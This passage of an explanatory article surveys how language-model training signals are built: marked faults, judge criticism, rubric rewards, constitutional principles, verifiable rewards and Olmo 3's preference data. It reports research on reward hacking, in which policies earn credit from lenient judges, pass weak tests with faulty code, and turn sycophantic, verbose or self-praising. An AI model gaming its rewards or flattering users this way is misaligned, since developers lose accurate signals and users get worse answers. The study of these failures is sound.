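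The extra detail took workers no extra time. They spent about six minutes per question marking the faults in one answer, and about the same time comparing four answers pair by pair. Writing an answer took about 15 minutes. Two workers seldom marked exactly the same words, but they agreed fairly well on whether a given sentence contained a false claim.

The resulting model made fewer errors of each kind than a model trained on the comparisons. When workers compared the two models' answers as a whole, the advantage was much less clear. They preferred the model trained on marked faults in 61 of 200 cases (30.5%) and the other model in 49 (24.5%), a gap that chance could easily produce.

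Separate rewards also conflict with each other. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, answers became about a third shorter, and the share of sentences that the reward model classified as factual fell from 86% to 76%. The policy copied long stretches of the passages when trained without the relevance reward, and ignored the passages and made things up when trained without the factuality reward. A rater who gives one overall verdict weighs these qualities against each other without recording how, whereas separate ratings leave that weighing to the developer.

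### Written criticism

A rater could also explain in words what is wrong with an answer. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used such criticism to train the judge rather than to train the policy directly. An expert criticises and scores a batch of the policy's answers. The judge, a model about as strong as the policy, learns to write the same kind of criticism before giving its own score. The policy then trains on the judge's scores for a few hundred steps, after which the expert criticises its new answers and the cycle repeats. These repeated rounds of criticism are a version of the fresh ratings that Gao and colleagues recommended to counter overoptimisation.

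The tests used two tasks. Qwen3-8B, an open model, wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, planned experiments for AI alignment research. The table shows how much of the possible improvement each method achieved, where 100% is the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores for around 100,000 answers.

| How the judge learned | Stories | Research plans |
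|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Guidance or examples in its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times less expert feedback | about 35%, with 30 times less |
| Fine-tuning on criticism, small budget | about 80%, with up to 20 times less | 100%, with up to 10 times less |
| Fine-tuning on criticism, larger budget | 100%, with 3 times less | 100% |

Putting feedback in the judge's prompt required no training but helped little, and for the research plans, a judge prompted this way did no better than an uninstructed one. The benefit came from fine-tuning the judge on the expert's written criticism. When the judge for the stories was trained only on the expert's scores, with as many examples as in the larger budget, the policy began to overoptimise within 200 steps of every update. A judge trained only on the criticism did as well as one trained on both. A likely reason is that many different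 rules fit a list of scores, and an explanation eliminates most of them.

However, larger Claude models gave the criticism in place of human experts, and their criticism may be easier for another language model to imitate than a novelist's would be. Models can also produce more of it. Even the smallest fine-tuning budget began with 3,000 criticisms, which would take a person 500 hours at ten minutes each. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

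### From criteria to a reward

A rubric is a written list of criteria against which someone scores an answer. Its author does the thinking once, and a language model can then apply the list to any number of answers. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the judge decides whether an answer $y$ meets each criterion ($c_j=1$) or not ($c_j=0$), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

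$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

One of their prompts describes a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units (milliequivalents), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table shortens the rubric for this prompt and applies it to two invented answers. The first restates the patient's values, calls his condition severe, calculates 780 and recommends giving all of it, without a warning. The second recommends 150 and explains why, but shows no calculation and repeats none of the patient's values.

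| Criterion | Weight | 780 units, strict judge | 780 units, lenient judge | 150 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why to correct only partly | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the calculation, then adjusts the dose for safety | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's values | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Calls the condition severe and urges caution | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
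| Doesn't give the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **0.32** | **0.51** | **0.49** |

Two of the criteria have two parts, and the first answer meets only one part of each. If the judge counts those criteria as met anyway, the riskier answer gets the higher reward.

Gunjal and colleagues trained the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that needs no value model. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt, 16 here, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

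They tested the results on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations from 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop it. They wrote about 48,000 criteria, or roughly ten per conversation. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 3,500 of the prompts and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Training | Score |
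|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a score with no guidance | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

In the last three rows, the judge read the criteria and gave a single overall score, which generally worked better than the weighted sum. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so these models were trained for the kind of test they took. But in a separate experiment, training on science rubrics also raised scores on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7% relative to training with a judge that had no guidance.

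Models wrote rubrics as useful as the physicians', but only when they had a reference answer to work from. This suggests that much of the human knowledge was in the reference answer, not in the list of criteria. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) similarly reports that graders' reliability was 0.888 with only the official answer and 0.880 with the full rubric. On essays, six writers' scores stayed within 0.04 of one another whether the graders had a 26-level rubric, only an answer key, or neither.

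### Meeting the criteria without getting better

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for judges as lenient as the one in the example. They trained a Qwen 2.5 model on medical and scientific rubrics. Every 25 steps, three stronger models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. With the weak judge GPT-4o-mini, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

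About a third of the wrongly credited criteria had several parts, and the answer met only some of them. In another third, the judge gave credit for something the answer implied but never stated. In the rest, it accepted a related claim or a mention of the right topic. The stronger judge made far fewer mistakes, but they were of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports other tricks that policies learn: sycophancy, verbosity and self-praise.

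A better judge doesn't help if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three strong models compare a model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the stronger judge. They chose the later answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but the earlier ones on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness had improved by about one point, but conciseness had fallen by almost three and factual correctness by nearly one.

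This probably happens because listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing everything that could be wrong with it. In the rubrics studied, 90% of the weight was for including something, and only about 9% was for avoiding faults or being correct. The bicarbonate rubric is similar, with 83% of its weight on things to include. A policy can therefore earn most of the points by adding material, whether or not it is true.

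All the judges in this experiment were language models, so the results don't show directly what patients or doctors would prefer. But such judges usually favour longer answers, which makes their preference for the untrained model's shorter ones more convincing. Adding penalties is an obvious remedy, though it may take a person to write good ones. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the model-written criteria about pitfalls, the score on HealthBench stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that anticipating a model's worst mistakes requires human expertise.

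Developers can at least learn when to stop training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from another model family to score the policy every 20 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities converge as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, this convergence stalled or reversed at about the point when scores from the strong models peaked, while the weak judge's scores kept rising.

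### What written criteria leave undecided

A rubric that lists criteria without weights can fail to settle which of two answers is better. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) compare two answers to a question about how to get to campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, and the other briefly recommends a single option. Each meets a different two of the four criteria. If the first answer's criteria weigh 0.35 each and the second's 0.15, the first wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, the second wins by the same margin.

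Six open models received the exact criterion scores for 1,345 conflicts of this kind and were told to withhold judgement, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of cases. Whenever a model kept its choice after the answers swapped places, it had picked the answer that met more criteria, a method the instructions forbade. Models that reasoned first violated the instructions in only two of 9,720 judgements. But when models had to read real answers without those instructions, even GPT-6.1-sol, in 29.8% of 400 conflicts, picked a winner without stating the extra assumption it needed.

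Scoring answers on separate criteria doesn't remove raters' disagreements either, because people can judge the same answer differently on the same criteria. Pan and colleagues tested this with the MultiPref data, in which people scored answers on separate criteria and also gave an overall preference. They applied a rule that picks an answer only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The rule contradicted a rater's overall preference 0.6% of the time when it used that rater's own scores, and 28.8% of the time when it used other raters' average scores for the same answers.

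Some standards may be impossible to put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 2.8 million texts that people had accepted, rewarded or voted for, from jokes and short stories to patents and code. Language models searched this data for criteria that predicted success. The researchers then compared how well the criteria predicted success with how well a model did when it also learned directly from the texts.

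They measured accuracy as the chance of ranking a successful text above an unsuccessful one, where guessing gives 0.5. For votes on Reddit stories, the criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792, so the criteria captured

$$\frac{0.665-0.5}{0.792-0.5}\approx 57\%$$

of what the full model could predict. In code, mathematics, journalism and law, the share was generally 85% or more. It was lower for fiction and academic peer review. Experts' selections were easier to put into words than votes by a crowd, and the gap tended to grow with the number of people judging.

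The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. A full model can also pick up clues unrelated to quality, such as the time of day when someone posted a story. When the researchers corrected for many such clues, the full model's figure for the stories fell towards 0.73. If the criteria's figure had stayed at 0.665, their share would be 72%. Another uncertainty is that models wrote the criteria, and an experienced editor might have better described what makes a story gripping. Spangher and colleagues estimate that further searching would add almost nothing, but their estimate covers only searching by models.

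The part missing from the criteria affects decisions. When the full model and the criteria disagreed about which academic papers were likely to attract citations, the model was right 4.4 times as often. This is a reason to keep collecting comparisons in fields such as fiction, where readers can choose the better story without being able to say why.

### General principles

Every new prompt needs its own rubric. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) avoids this by applying one list of principles to every prompt. As Ye and Benton summarise it, people write the principles in ordinary language, and language models use them to generate fine-tuning examples and preference data. To label a preference, a model reads two answers and a principle and picks the answer that fits the principle better. These choices then train a reward model, as human raters' choices would. Researchers call this reinforcement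 learning from AI feedback.

Developers have since written much longer documents of this kind, including OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In this approach, people set the standards and the model makes each judgement. Anyone can read and dispute the standards, which is impossible with a reward model's parameters.

But a general principle leaves many decisions to the model that applies it. Gunjal and colleagues tried using a fixed list of criteria for all prompts, such as being concise and correct. It did worse than rubrics written for each prompt because it missed what particular questions required. Two principles can also conflict, as the criteria in the campus example do, and unless the document ranks them, the model has to choose between them. A well-meant principle can also reward a model for deferring to users who are wrong, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues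 found with social harmony.

### Tests instead of verdicts

For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is right. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a paper on an earlier open model in the Olmo family, describes the simplest case, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a mathematics problem and is rewarded only if its answer is correct, and PPO uses that reward to train it. In the rubric formula, this is a rubric with a single criterion.

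People still write the problem and supply its answer, or write the tests that a program has to pass. They don't judge the model's outputs, so a developer can run millions of attempts without further human work, and the model can't earn a reward by sounding convincing. But the reward is only as good as the test, and Wen and colleagues' models learned to pass simple tests with faulty code. A test of the final answer also doesn't check the model's reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that adds criteria that penalise faulty reasoning behind correct answers. In one study it covers, a mix of checkable rewards and rubrics did better than either alone.

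### Where Olmo 3's labels come from

Most companies don't disclose which of their labels come from people. Olmo 3 is an exception, because its developers documented the training openly. *Olmo 3* (2025) covers supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning as separate stages. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the developers made the preference pairs for the second of these, which uses DPO:

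| Training signal | How one answer came to count as better |
|---|---|
| 125,000 preference pairs | Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one |
| 125,000 preference pairs | A GPT model compared the answers |
| Reinforcement learning | A check found the answer correct |

No rater judged any of these answers. In the first row, the larger model's answer was always marked as preferred, without any judging. People contributed the assumption that a larger model usually answers better, but these labels depend only on which model wrote the answer, so they contain no human judgement about the answer itself.

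Training without human raters still produced habits that critics blame on them. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed sycophantically more than twice as often after DPO as before it, and later reinforcement learning did not undo the change. Training on the pairs from the large and small Qwen models increased sycophancy more than training on the pairs that GPT had judged. Two models differ in their habits as well as their quality, and DPO does not separate the difference the developer cares about from the others.

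### Who supplies the human part

As models take over individual verdicts, the remaining human work is shifting to people with specialist knowledge. The workers who marked faults for Wu and colleagues earned about $16.50 an hour and needed no expertise in the subject, because they had the passages in front of them. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, producing more than 180 each on average. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, researchers have built similar tests for professional work in law, finance, science and consulting. Data companies such as Scale AI and Mercor now recruit doctors, lawyers and engineers for this kind of work.

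Experts are paid more per hour than crowd workers, so developers have a strong reason to use experts' time sparingly. Gunjal and colleagues had models write most of their rubrics because few human ones existed, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained on rubrics that another group had generated automatically. The experiments suggest using experts' time for reference answers and for the mistakes a model is likely to make. Models can turn a good reference answer into a usable list of criteria, but they seem to be poor at predicting their own worst errors.
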